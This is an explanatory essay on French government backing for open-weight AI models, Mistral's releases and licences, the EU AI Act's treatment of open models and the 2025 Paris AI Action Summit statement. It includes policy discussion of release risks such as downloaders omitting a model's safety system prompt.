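# France, Mistral and the Paris AI Action Summit's support for open AI models

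## Open weights and the French position before the summit (2023 to January 2025)

The AI Action Summit brought governments, companies and researchers to Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. France, the host, used it to promote AI models that anyone can download. China signed the closing statement, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not. By then French officials had been arguing for such models for nearly two years, and over the same period Mistral AI, a Paris start-up, had published several of the best ones. The significance of the signatures therefore depends on whether France was defending a principle or a company. Other governments had less to agree with if it was defending a company, but agreement on a principle might be the start of a release norm, a shared rule or expectation about when, how and after what tests a developer may publish a model.

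### What a downloader gets

A language model is in effect a very large formula, and its weights are the numbers that training sets. Mistral's first model has about 7 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up roughly 14 gigabytes, small enough for a good laptop.

A model has open weights if anyone who accepts the licence can download and run its trained parameters, whether or not the training data or code are included. A permissive licence such as Apache 2.0 allows commercial use and modification with few conditions, while a restricted licence excludes some users or uses, such as large companies or resale as a hosted service. A developer can instead keep the parameters on its own servers and sell access over the internet, as OpenAI does with GPT-4. This lets the developer see and filter traffic, fix a fault quickly for everyone, and cut off any user.

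Open-source AI is a stricter standard than open weights. The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that maintains the usual definition of open-source software, also has a definition for AI. It requires the freedom to use, study, modify and share a system, the complete training code, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Mistral's models do not meet this definition, although French politicians call them open source. The papers on the company's 2023 models describe the architecture in detail but give almost no information about the training data.

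Supporters of publishing a model's weights argue that it lets outside researchers test the model for faults without asking permission. Small firms can adapt the model to their own field by training it a little further (fine-tuning), without paying for the original training run. A ministry or a hospital can run it on its own machines, and can keep running it if the developer goes bankrupt or a foreign government imposes sanctions. French officials emphasized this independence most. It is usually called AI sovereignty, meaning the ability to run AI that no foreign company or government can switch off.

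The case against open weights is that publication cannot be undone. If somebody discovers a year later that a model is good at helping with cyberattacks, the developer cannot recall the copies, repair them or see who is using them. Downloaders also control the safeguards. *Mistral 7B* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of a system prompt, an instruction placed before the user's question, that told the model to avoid harmful content. With the prompt, the model declined all 175 unsafe requests. But whoever runs the model can leave the prompt out, and the model scored slightly higher without it on MT-Bench, a test of conversational quality (6.84 against 6.58). This hardly mattered for a small model in 2023, because it could not do much damage. The disagreement is about what happens as models improve, and someone could consistently favour publishing a weak model but oppose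 publishing a strong one.

### Mistral's first two models

Mistral began in April 2023. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, came from Google, and his co-founders, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, came from Meta. In June, with few employees and no product, it raised €105 million, which Tech Monitor described as Europe's largest seed round. pnote.eu's *AI at the Paris doorstep* (2023) summed up the company's stated aim as building state-of-the-art language models in the open.

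Mistral 7B followed in September 2023 under Apache 2.0. In Mistral's own tests, it beat the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, Meta's open-weight model, on every benchmark, and on reasoning it performed like a Llama 2 more than three times its size. Mistral also made a chat version by fine-tuning the model on public datasets. Jiang and colleagues offered this as proof that anyone could adapt the model easily, which could help people who meant harm as well as legitimate users.

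Mixtral 8x7B, released in December, used a design called a mixture of experts. Each layer of the network holds eight blocks, the "experts", and a small router picks two of them for every token (a word or piece of a word) and adds up their outputs. The model therefore has 47 billion parameters in memory but uses only 13 billion at a time, so it computes about as fast as a much smaller model. *Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024) reported a score of 70.6% on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, against 70.0% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and 69.9% for the largest Llama 2. These margins are narrow, and Mistral ran the tests itself. The paper also reproduced a public ranking in which people vote between anonymous answers, which is better evidence. On 22 December 2023, Mixtral ranked above GPT-3.5 and every other open-weight model, and only proprietary models ranked higher.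 GPT-4 was still well ahead. Mistral, then eight months old, had given away, for any use, a model about as good as the one behind the free version of ChatGPT.

### Innovate first, regulate later

President Emmanuel Macron supported Mistral before it had a product to show. Mensch questioned him on stage at the VivaTech trade fair in June 2023. French Tech Journal's *In The Spotlight* (2023) reports that Mensch accepted the need for regulation but saw a strong risk that the European Union's draft AI Act would hamper innovation. Macron shared this concern. He said the worst outcome would be for Europe to invest less than America and China, produce no champions and "decide to start with regulation", as quoted in Kramer Levin's *France's Take on Artificial Intelligence and on the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*. He promised instead to "invest like crazy", according to Vanham and Gordon's (2023)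 report from the event, *France President Emmanuel Macron isn't worried about A.I. destroying humanity*.

Open models were a small part of that investment. OpenForum Europe's *France announces investment on open source in artificial intelligence* described a €40 million commitment to open-source language models. But according to the French government's press release on the plan, *France 2030* (2023), the €40 million was for "digital commons", chiefly open datasets, and the scheme might also support published models. By comparison, university research clusters got €500 million.

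The argument intensified in November, when the AI Act reached its last round of talks. The European Parliament wanted duties on foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build their products. Mensch objected that a law should regulate uses and leave the underlying "engine" alone. On 16 November, Willison (2023) recorded him comparing models to the C programming language, which nobody regulates even though someone might write malware in it. The comparison is weaker than it sounds because a capable model, unlike a programming language, may contain a good deal of information about malware. A day later Macron similarly told a start-up event that the law should "regulate the uses, rather than the technologies themselves", according to the agency report in Manila Bulletin's *France's Macron warns against 'punitive' AI regulation* (2023).

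France, Germany and Italy then put the idea into a joint paper. It proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models, according to the wording Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) published on 20 November. Agence Europe's *France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models* reported that developers would publish technical sheets with the model's intended uses and the results of bias studies, and that a European body would draw up guidelines. The proposal applied whether or not a model's weights were open. Meyer (2023) pointed out in *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* that it would have spared GPT-4, a closed American model, as much as Mistral's models, and would have put the legal duties on applications such as ChatGPT.

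Meyer thought the motive was domestic. Germany had its own developer, Aleph Alpha. Cédric O, a Mistral co-founder who had been Macron's digital minister until the year before, handled the company's lobbying. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, publicly objected to a former minister lobbying on his old portfolio. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, rejected the three governments' proposal outright, arguing that even self-regulation needed minimum standards for transparency and cybersecurity.

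The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023, the same day that Mistral put Mixtral's weights online. Three days later, in Toulouse, Macron was still criticising the rules. Brussels Signal's *EU's AI regulation framework 'not a good idea', Macron says* (2023) reports that he warned Europe would end up regulating "things that we no longer produce or invent" and hinted that the rules might need another look if they cost Europe its leading companies. The Slovenian technology site Računalniške novice reports that he gave Mistral as his example of "French genius".

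### What the AI Act exempts

France did not get its way on the main point. The Act, which the EU adopted in June 2024, places legal duties on the developers of general-purpose models, and its exemption for open models is narrow. Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024), a law firm's guide, lists two duties from which developers of open models are exempt: writing technical documentation for the authorities, and supplying information to companies that build the model into their products. To qualify, a developer must use a free and open-source licence that allows access, use, modification and distribution, and must publish the weights along with information on the model's architecture and use. The Act does not require the training code. Its definition of open source is therefore much closer to open weights under a permissive licence than to the Open Source Initiative's standard.

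Providers of open models must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. This is because publishing a model under an open licence does not necessarily reveal what data went into it, according to Recital 104 of the Act, which DATUREX reproduces.

The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, which the Act defines by their high-impact capabilities and their effect on the European market. Article 51 presumes such capabilities in any model whose training took more than 10^25 FLOP, or arithmetic operations. Lawmakers could excuse open developers from paperwork because publishing a model already provides some of the same information. For the most powerful models, the Act's requirements include safety testing, measures to reduce the risks and reports of serious incidents. Publishing the weights replaces none of these, and once the weights are public, the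 developer can no longer withdraw the model if the tests missed something.

How high is 10^25? A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per parameter per token of training text:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters active at a time and D is the number of training tokens. Mixtral has 13 billion active parameters, so it would have needed about 130 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. Meta used about 15 trillion for Llama 3 in 2024, which was a large amount. Neither of the models that Mistral had published by the end of the talks can have been close to the threshold, so the dispute was over models that France hoped the company would build next.

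### A principle or a company

On 26 February 2024 Mistral announced Mistral Large, its strongest model so far, without publishing the weights. Customers could use it through Mistral's own service or through Microsoft's cloud, under a partnership that included a small investment by Microsoft. Ten days earlier, at the opening of an AI centre in Paris, the economy minister, Bruno Le Maire, had told Google's chief executive that France would innovate before regulating, and had cited Mensch as a talent who had started at Google. He argued that people who begin by regulating an innovation usually have not mastered it (Le Maire, 2024, *Discours de Bruno Le Maire à l'occasion de l'ouverture du Hub IA*).

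The timing was awkward for anyone who already suspected that France had fought for one firm. DataEthics.eu's *How the EU Became World Champion in Democratic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* had directly claimed that Mistral led Macron to oppose parts of the AI Act. In February 2025, GZERO Media's *France puts the AI in laissez-faire* still described the episode as a failed attempt to water down the law for domestic companies.

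Within days, Mireille Clapot, a deputy from Macron's own party, asked the digital minister, Marina Ferrari, in the National Assembly for her view of Mistral's giving up open source and of the Microsoft deal. Ferrari replied, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Intelligence artificielle*, that Mistral had combined open and commercial models from the start, and that France should be glad a young company could strike such a partnership. She said that more ways to reach customers would keep Europe in the market and reduce the risk of concentration.

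A better defence is that France did not invent its support for openness to benefit Mistral. Pouget (2024) notes in *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI* that Macron had promoted openness in AI since at least 2018, five years before Mistral existed, and that the French government had treated open-source software as a route to sovereignty for at least a decade. The state had also lent its Jean Zay supercomputer to train BLOOM, an early large open model. But when the principle conflicted with Mistral's interests over Mistral Large, the government sided with the company.

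Mistral did not abandon open weights. It began to ration them:

| Model | Date | Parameters | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | September 2023 | 7 billion | Open weights, Apache 2.0 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | December 2023 | 47 billion (13 billion active) | Open weights, Apache 2.0 |
| Mistral Large | February 2024 | Undisclosed | Service only |
| Mixtral 8x22B | April 2024 | 141 billion (39 billion active) | Open weights, Apache 2.0 |
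| Codestral | May 2024 | 22 billion | Open weights, no commercial use without a paid licence |
| Mistral Large 2 | July 2024 | 123 billion | Open weights, no commercial use without a paid licence |
| Mistral Small 3 | January 2025 | 24 billion | Open weights, Apache 2.0 |

By the same rule of thumb, Mistral Large 2 would cross 10^25 FLOP if trained on about 14 trillion tokens, an ordinary amount for 2024. Even below that threshold, it would have had trouble claiming the open-source exemption because its licence barred free commercial use.

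In March 2024, the government-appointed Artificial Intelligence Commission published the fullest French case for openness, *Our AI* (2024). It started from market power. One American company held 80% of the market in graphics processor design, and three captured 80% of the growth in French cloud spending. The Commission argued that an open ecosystem of developers would bring transparency, pluralism and competition, and could help with security by supporting defences against malicious use. It also proposed an international fund of €500 million a year for public-interest AI, meaning data, tools and models funded as shared goods and not mainly for profit. The report's summary acknowledges that AI opens new possibilities for cyberattacks and disinformation, but does not address the problem that nobody can recall published weights. Mensch and Cédric O sat on the Commission, as did Yann LeCun of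 Meta, the maker of Llama. Members served in a personal capacity, but a group with this membership was unlikely to dwell on the case against openness.

### Bletchley and DeepSeek

When the Commission dismissed "horror scenarios" about the end of humanity, it put France at odds with a process the country had formally joined. In November 2023 the United Kingdom had held the first AI summit at Bletchley Park, on the misuse of the most advanced models and the loss of human control over them. Twenty-eight countries signed its declaration, including France, the United States and China. Trivium China's *Safe AI in the City of Lights* (2024) mentions China's signature in its note on the May 2024 joint statement by France and China on AI governance. The governments that disagreed in Paris had all signed the Bletchley text on severe risks fifteen months earlier, but it set no rules for publishing weights.

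France suspected that talk of AI's dangers was also a way to keep others out. Pouget writes that when an American order made cloud providers report foreign customers training powerful models, the French Commission saw it as an attempt to slow down foreign developers and reinforce American domination. He thought a summit focused on openness could appeal to the many countries whose bigger fear was missing out on AI. But he warned that France would have to persuade them it was not just protecting its own would-be champions, and would have to propose a response to the risks instead of denying them.

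On 20 January 2025, three weeks before the summit, the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. On tests of mathematics and programming, it roughly matched o1, a leading OpenAI model available only as a service. DeepSeek released the weights under the MIT licence, which is at least as permissive as Apache 2.0. It also published a paper on the training method, but did not release the training data. A week later, the American chip maker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day.

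R1 strengthened the French argument by showing that an open-weight model could come close to the best closed ones. A French company could run it on its own servers with no connection to DeepSeek or to any company in California. But the strongest open model was now Chinese, which did little for Mistral. R1 also exposed a weakness in the AI Act's compute threshold. DeepSeek had built it on a model with 37 billion active parameters, trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk.

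## The February 2025 summit and the statement China signed

Three weeks after DeepSeek published R1, more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries gathered at the Grand Palais in Paris for the AI Action Summit, which France co-chaired with India. Britain had called its earlier meeting at Bletchley the AI Safety Summit. *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a shift from managing risks to adoption, investment and access for poorer countries. Britain had limited Bletchley to 100 people from 30 countries. The much larger Paris meeting suited France, which was looking for investors, but made precise agreement harder.

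### Macron's speeches

President Macron closed the first day by announcing €109 billion of private investment in France, much of it for data centres. He offered investors 35 sites and surplus nuclear electricity, and promised to approve projects as quickly as France had rebuilt Notre-Dame. In the official transcript, *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), he mentioned Mistral once, as a supplier that had just finalised an agreement with Peugeot and Citroën. He used the deal to urge European companies to "buy European", as he thought American, Chinese and Indian companies already bought from domestic suppliers. He did not mention open models, and came closest when he said he hoped to work "in an open world" with American, Chinese and Indian partners.

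Much of the money was foreign. Clara Chappaz, the minister for AI, told a parliamentary committee in March that a partnership with the United Arab Emirates accounted for €50 billion of it, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2025). Arnaud Le Gall, an opposition deputy, objected that the Emirati fund was also backing Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project in the United States. Chappaz replied that France should not dwell on who was paying, because without computing capacity there would be no models. Her argument is fair on industrial grounds but hard to reconcile with AI sovereignty, since a company can own its weights and still depend on someone else's computers.

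On the second day, Macron called for "just and open access to these innovations for the entire planet", as quoted in The Express Tribune's *France's Macron calls for equal access to AI for all nations* (2025). That could mean weights that anyone can download or a cheap subscription to a closed model. Hallam (2025) reports in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* that, in the same closing address, Macron supported cutting red tape but argued that people would reject AI without enough regulation to make it trustworthy.

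His envoy for the summit, Anne Bouverot, had made the case for open models far more directly. On 5 February, before the summit began, she told deputies that France was betting on open source and its own talent in response to American and Chinese advances. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 31* (2025) records her argument that DeepSeek had shown open source to be a cheaper and more agile route for newcomers, one that Mistral and Kyutai, a Paris research laboratory, had also chosen. But she wanted French and then European models, because DeepSeek could give slanted answers to some political questions. Julien Nocetti, a foreign ministry adviser speaking for himself, added that DeepSeek was not fully open source and that states could exploit open-source communities for political or strategic ends.

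### Two meanings of "open"

The summit's main text was the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet, or Paris Statement, dated 11 February. It has six numbered paragraphs, and a footnote limits it to civil uses of AI. The English version published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) has two passages that people cite as support for open AI.

In the statement's first paragraph, the participants write that their actions rest on the principles of science, solutions and policy standards. They describe the solutions as "focusing on open AI models in compliance with countries frameworks". This is the only mention of open models in the text. It describes the emphasis of the summit's work and contains no promise to publish a model, fund one or let one be published. The text never defines an open model, so the phrase could cover anything from open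 weights under a restricted licence to fully open-source AI. The words "in compliance with countries frameworks" matter most for a release norm, because they leave the rules to each government. A signatory could forbid its companies to publish their weights, or let them publish any model untested, and still comply with the text.

The second passage, from a list of priorities, is "ensuring AI is open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy", taking international frameworks into account. Here "open" describes AI in general. The Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive pour la population* (2025), its translation from the English, renders the word as *ouverte à tous*, "open to all", whereas the models in the first paragraph are *ouverts*. The French presidency, at least, evidently understood the second passage to be about access. Chappaz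 conflated the two ideas in March when she told deputies that open models were "therefore" accessible to everyone. Open models are easier to obtain, but a hospital without suitable computers may get more use from a closed model that it can reach through a browser.

This second passage at least sets a goal, but it includes no means of reaching it and no order of priority among its aims. If publishing a model's weights would make the model more open but less safe, a signatory can choose either openness or safety.

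The statement also mentions openness in its plan for a public-interest AI platform, which would support "openness and transparency" along with data, computing power and training. The platform became Current AI. A footnote in the French translation names the nine founding members: Kenya, Germany, Chile, Finland, Slovenia, France, Nigeria, Morocco and India. China signed the statement but was not a founding member.

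A usable rule on releasing weights would have to identify the models it covers, perhaps by a training compute threshold or by capability, require particular tests before publication, and name somebody to judge the results. Governments might also want a duty to notify one another before a very capable model goes online, and some consequence for developers that ignore the rule. The Paris Statement has none of these provisions. All 27 members of the European Union signed it, and although they already had a law with a compute threshold and safety duties, the statement includes nothing from it.

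On safety, the signatories "commend" the role of the Bletchley and Seoul summits but only "note" the voluntary commitments that began there. Their own pledges are to keep addressing AI's risks to "information integrity" and to continue working on transparency. The statement does not mention cyberattacks or biological weapons, the misuses that make releasing a powerful model hardest to defend.

### The draft and the signatures

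EU delegations received a near-final draft, the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), four days before the statement's release. Both passages on openness are identical in the draft and the final text. The most substantial change is in the paragraph on governance, where the draft said participants had "worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance" and the final version says only that they take note of efforts and discussions in international forums. Neither document identifies who asked for the change. The change suggests that negotiators were still arguing about who governs AI in the last days, after they had settled the wording on open models. They may have argued about openness earlier, since this draft was itself a revision.

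Published counts of the signatories vary, but 60 is the figure to use because it matches the full lists published by the Canadian and French governments. Both lists have 58 states, including the Vatican, plus the European Union and the African Union Commission. The Jersey Evening Post's *Refusal to sign AI declaration* gives the same total, counting 57 countries, the Vatican and the two unions. CSIS counts 61 countries and regional blocs, and Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit* gives 61 countries. The extra one may come from a misreading of early reports such as Silicon UK's *US, UK Refuse To Sign AI Declaration*, which refers to "60 other signatories" and then includes France among them. In March, a French deputy, Céline Calvez, told Chappaz's hearing that more than 100 countries had signed, apparently confusing the signatories with the participants.

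Which states signed matters more than how many did. Nearly half were EU members, which share one AI law. China and France, where DeepSeek and Mistral are based, both signed. The United States did not sign, though it is home to Meta, then the best-known Western publisher of open weights.

### Why two governments refused

The reasons the UK and US gave for refusing to sign the declaration do not support the idea that the split was about openness, though news reports made it easy to think so. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* described the text as a pledge of an "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" approach to AI.

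The British government gave a consistent explanation for not signing the declaration. Lord Vallance, a minister in the House of Lords, wrote on 26 February that Britain agreed with much of the text, but that it offered too little "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal adequately with harder questions about national security (Vallance, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence*). In July another minister, Baroness Twycross (2025), repeated the point about governance in a letter to a fellow peer and mentioned that Britain had signed the summit's agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity. Downing Street denied following the United States, and the prime minister's spokesman claimed not to know why the Americans had not signed. Jeni Tennison, who runs the non-profit Connected by Data, told Computer Weekly it was unclear whether Britain objected to anything in particular or wanted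 to stay on good terms with President Trump and American investors. Chappaz told deputies that Britain had been heavily involved in preparing the summit, which makes a late political decision plausible but does not prove one.

Britain said the text lacked substance. Its concern about national security may well have included the publication of powerful models, but open weights do not appear in any of these explanations.

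The United States objected for nearly the opposite reason. Vice-President JD Vance opened his speech by saying he had come to discuss AI opportunity, not AI safety. In *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, Vance (2025) then made four main points: American AI should remain the world's gold standard, excessive regulation could kill the industry, AI must be free of ideological bias, and it should create jobs for American workers. None concerns whether developers publish their models' weights. He attacked two EU laws by name, the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, and the GDPR, which covers personal data. He also argued that restricting AI would unfairly benefit incumbents, as supporters of open models often do.

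The speech was about AI policy and did not go through the Paris Statement clause by clause. The more specific American objections are known only from reports. CSIS writes that the United States reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. LBC's *UK appears not to have signed leaders’ declaration at AI summit* (2025) mentions reported American concerns about wording said to include "sustainable and inclusive AI". Those words are close to the statement's title, so small changes to the body would hardly have resolved the concerns.

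The best evidence for the common reading is Vance's warning about China. Without naming the country, he spoke of cheap technology that authoritarian regimes subsidise and export, and said that partnering with them meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". Hallam connects the remark to DeepSeek. An American government that feared the spread of Chinese models had some reason to avoid endorsing open ones. But Vance's examples were surveillance cameras and 5G equipment, and his complaint was about who supplies the technology. Open models are an imperfect comparison, because anyone can run a downloaded model without a connection to its developer. The model can still carry its maker's political slant, as Bouverot had pointed out.

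In July 2025, five months after the summit, the Trump administration made its position on open models explicit. *America's AI Action Plan* encourages both open-source and open-weight AI, for reasons similar to those of the French government. Start-ups can build on open models without depending on a closed provider, and companies and governments can use them with sensitive data that they cannot send to an outside supplier. The plan also argues that open models could become global standards in some fields and therefore have geostrategic value, so America needs leading open models founded on American values. It leaves developers to decide whether to release their models openly, but says the federal government should create a supportive environment for open models.

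The plan reflects American policy in July, by which time competition from DeepSeek may have strengthened the administration's enthusiasm for open models. Even so, the plan is hard to reconcile with the idea that the United States refused to sign because the text favoured open models. It also shows that a government can favour open models and still be unlikely to agree to a shared norm for releasing them. If the developer alone decides whether to release a model, there is little basis for an international rule requiring tests before publication.

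### Why China signed

China sent Zhang Guoqing, a vice premier and President Xi Jinping's special representative. A vice minister of science and technology had led its delegation at Bletchley, according to Geopolitechs' *China's Vice Premier ZHANG Guoqing will attend Paris AI Action Summit* (2025). Zhang called for AI to be developed for good, for deeper cooperation on innovation and for better global governance. Xinhua's official report of his speech, *China willing to promote AI development with other countries* (2025), does not mention open source.

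Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun, asked about DeepSeek on 10 February, said that China advocated open-source AI to make the technology more accessible and share its benefits among countries, according to Global Times' *China opposes drawing ideological lines, says FM* (2025). Global Times also reported that two days later he responded to Vance's speech by repeating that AI technologies should be open-sourced. Chinese officials endorsed open models more plainly than Macron had in his first speech. They presented openness as help for developing countries and did not discuss conditions for publishing a dangerous model.

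China also had reasons to sign that were unrelated to open models. On 7 February another ministry spokesman, Lin Jian, said Beijing wanted closer exchanges, progress on the UN's Global Digital Compact, and foreign participation in China's own World AI Conference later that year. The Paris Statement cites the compact twice and lists the conference among the next milestones. Both were already in the draft of 7 February. Signing therefore brought China recognition for a UN process it favoured and an event it was hosting, and the statement's deference to national frameworks left China's domestic controls alone. China gave up little by signing, and nobody in Paris asked whether it would accept limits on what DeepSeek or Alibaba may publish, so its signature does not show whether it would.

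### The argument over safety

In Paris, people argued about the dangers of open models mostly at side events. On 10 February the Tony Blair Institute put Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who had led the first International AI Safety Report, on a panel with Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister. Fu said that Chinese academics and companies considered open source, despite its risks, a good way to find and fix vulnerabilities quickly, and were more worried about the complete opacity of some large companies' models. Bengio answered that bad actors could misuse open models, but acknowledged that it was easier to spot problems in them. This account comes from Fu's side, in *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025), published by CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University. Silicon UK also reported both of Bengio's points.

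Bengio could concede this without giving up his position, because the two of them had different dangers in mind. Inspection works well against accidents but poorly against deliberate misuse. If a model gives wrong doses for a medicine, outsiders who have the weights can find the fault, the developer can publish a corrected version, and honest users will switch to it. If a model is good at writing malware, outsiders can discover that too, but an attacker will keep the old copy.

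Mozilla's *Paris AI Action Summit* went further than Fu. Mitchell Baker, who chaired the Firefox developer Mozilla and sat on the summit's steering committee, wrote that people at Bletchley had treated open-source AI as a risk, whereas Paris brought growing recognition that openness was essential to safety. She cited Narendra Modi, the Indian prime minister, who had called for open-source systems to increase trust and reduce bias, and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, who had presented open-source collaboration as part of Europe's approach. She also welcomed ROOST, a new non-profit that makes safety tools freely available. This is good evidence that the political mood had changed, but it does not address Bengio's point about misuse. Open safety tools also differ from open weights, since a developer can use a free content filter to protect a closed model.

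Other critics attacked the summit for neglecting safety. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which sells access to its models and keeps their weights private, called it a "missed opportunity", according to CSIS. The Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign the declaration because it found the text vague and unambitious. Gaia Marcus, who directs the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told Computer Weekly that the declaration did not build on the safety commitments of earlier summits and gave no way to hold companies accountable. These objections were similar to Britain's, and a government could have addressed them by requiring tests and reporting while still supporting open models.

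Marcus did see promise in the new public-interest foundation, provided it had enough support and stayed independent. Mike Bracken of the consultancy Public Digital told Computer Weekly that he had attended many government events that produced handshakes and warm words, and that the institutions and money coming out of Paris mattered far more than the communiqué.

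## Current AI and Mistral's releases after the summit (2025 and 2026)

The main institution to come out of the Paris summit was Current AI, a foundation for public-interest AI that launched on the summit's second day. Its founder, Martin Tisné, was France's special envoy for public-interest AI at the summit. He also ran the AI Collaborative, which was one of the foundation's first funders and part of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar's philanthropy. *France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation* (Kahn, 2025) reported an initial endowment of $400 million and a goal of $2.5 billion over five years. The goal comes to $500 million a year, close to the €500 million a year that the French AI Commission proposed in 2024 for an international fund.

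### Who pays for Current AI, and for what

The launch announcement, MacArthur Foundation's *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025), lists the French government, the AI Collaborative, Google, Salesforce and the Ford, MacArthur and McGovern foundations as core partners, but does not break down the $400 million by donor. Its nine country partners match the founding members in the Paris Statement's footnote, except that Switzerland replaces India. China, the United States and the United Kingdom are not among them.

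Tisné told Kahn that countries other than the United States and China had more in common than they thought. He was appealing to those countries, so China's absence was probably not a snub by either side. But it means Current AI gives France and China no forum to discuss how to release models.

The foundation works on data, openness and accountability. Its data work aims to open up valuable local datasets in fields such as healthcare, education and the media. Openness covers open standards and tools, and accountability covers transparency, auditing and public engagement. Tisné argued that data, not computing power, was the bottleneck for public-interest AI. Governments hold much of the data researchers would need, for example to work on cancer, but the public cannot easily access it. He also wanted to support small models for particular uses, which he considered easier to deploy safely.

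Current AI mainly funds data and tools, with some room for small models. This is a sensible use of limited money, but it avoids the hard cases, since hardly anyone objects to publishing a small model that transcribes speech. Public datasets help closed developers as much as open ones. That may be why Google could support the foundation even though its founder worried about power concentrating in a few firms with proprietary models. Arthur Mensch of Mistral endorsed it as a "champion", as did Fidji Simo, who then sat on OpenAI's board.

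Ayah Bdeir, who had founded the electronics-kit company littleBits, became chief executive of Current AI. It made its first grants in mid-2026, well over a year after the launch, giving four grantees a total of $3.2 million. That is 0.8% of the $400 million and a little over 0.1% of the five-year goal. Endowments normally spend only a few per cent of their capital a year, but even a 4% rate would have meant $16 million a year, five times the first round.

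Current AI has also supported an open chatbot and built a device that runs AI offline, working with Bhashini, the Indian government's language-technology programme, on the device. The device shows a practical benefit of open weights that French officials seldom mentioned. Without an internet connection, the model has to be stored on the device, so its developer must be willing to release the weights. Someone still has to train and publish a suitable model, and Current AI's budget gives it little influence over what the large developers release. By comparison, Mistral raised €1.7 billion in a single round in September 2025, led by the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML.

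### What Mistral published, and on what terms

Three months after the summit, Mistral released a closed model, Medium 3. Its later flagships all came with open weights, but under licences that differ a good deal:

| Model | Date | Parameters | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium 3 | May 2025 | Undisclosed | Service only |
| Mistral Large 3 | December 2025 | 675 billion (41 billion active) | Open weights, Apache 2.0 |
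| Devstral 2 | December 2025 | 123 billion | Open weights, modified MIT: no rights for companies with monthly revenue above $20 million |
| Medium 3.5 | April 2026 | 128 billion | Open weights, modified MIT |
| Mistral Large 4 | October 2026 | About 1 trillion (52 billion active) | Open weights, separate licence needed by companies that sell hosted models |

Large 3 was the most generous of these. Commercial use of its predecessor, Large 2, had required a paid licence. Mistral released Large 3, which is more than five times as large, under Apache 2.0, together with three small models of 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters (Mistral, 2025). The company reported that Large 3 entered LMArena, a public ranking based on votes, in sixth place among open models.

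Devstral 2, a programming model, came out the same month on much tighter terms. The ordinary MIT licence requires little more than keeping the copyright notice. Mistral's *Modified MIT License* (2025) grants the same broad permission, but not to anyone whose company or employer had worldwide revenue above $20 million in the preceding month. The limit also covers modified versions, including those made by third parties. A larger company can use Mistral's own service or request a commercial licence, which Mistral may grant "at its sole discretion". Despite its name, this is a restricted licence, and a growing business loses its rights as soon as its monthly revenue exceeds the limit.

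Medium 3.5 also has a modified MIT licence, according to Mistral (2026). The model-tracking site LabIndex lists it at 128 billion parameters, all active at once.

When Mistral released Codestral in 2024, it explained its commercial reasons for using restricted licences. It said it was pleased that other companies built high-margin products on its models, but that this sometimes failed to contribute to its own "success, research, and independence". Training a model is expensive and copying it costs almost nothing, so a cloud company with cheaper servers can download a permissively licensed model and sell access for less than the developer charges.

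Mixing licences can give Mistral some of the benefit of openness without that loss. Permissive releases attract developers who learn to use Mistral's models and may later pay for support or customisation. Restricted licences let small firms and researchers use models for free but require the customers best able to pay to negotiate. Closed models are available only through Mistral's service or its chosen partners. On this view, openness is a pricing decision that Mistral makes separately for each model, which would make it hard for the French government to promise other countries anything about what Mistral will publish.

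Mistral has not published the training data for any model in the table. Nor has it released the complete training code, so even Large 3 does not meet the Open Source Initiative's standard, although the company described the release as open-sourcing its models. The *Mistral Transparency Report*, from Stanford CRFM, a research centre that grades AI developers on disclosure, examined what Mistral reveals about training on its customers' data and found that the terms of service gave some information but did not directly answer the question. A full account of the training data could help competitors and lead copyright holders to sue, so there are obvious business reasons not to publish one, but without it outsiders cannot check what a model has learned from.

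### A preview, then the weights

Mistral Large 4, which the company nicknamed "le Chonk", is Mistral's largest model and the first it released in stages. Developers got access through Mistral's monitored service on 6 October 2026, and the company planned to publish the weights by the end of the month. Mistral said that until then, security companies, vetted partners and state authorities would attack the same model to find its faults ("red-teaming"), using it with less moderation and more cyber capability than the public had.

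When Mistral announced Large 4, the model's weights were not yet available. Le Recul's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) counted six uses of "open-weight" in the announcement, while the technical documentation still listed both the weights and the licence as "Coming soon". Stanciuc's *Europe's Mistral launches Large 4 to challenge China's lead* (2026) gave 27 October as the planned release date, but the weights appeared on 29 October.

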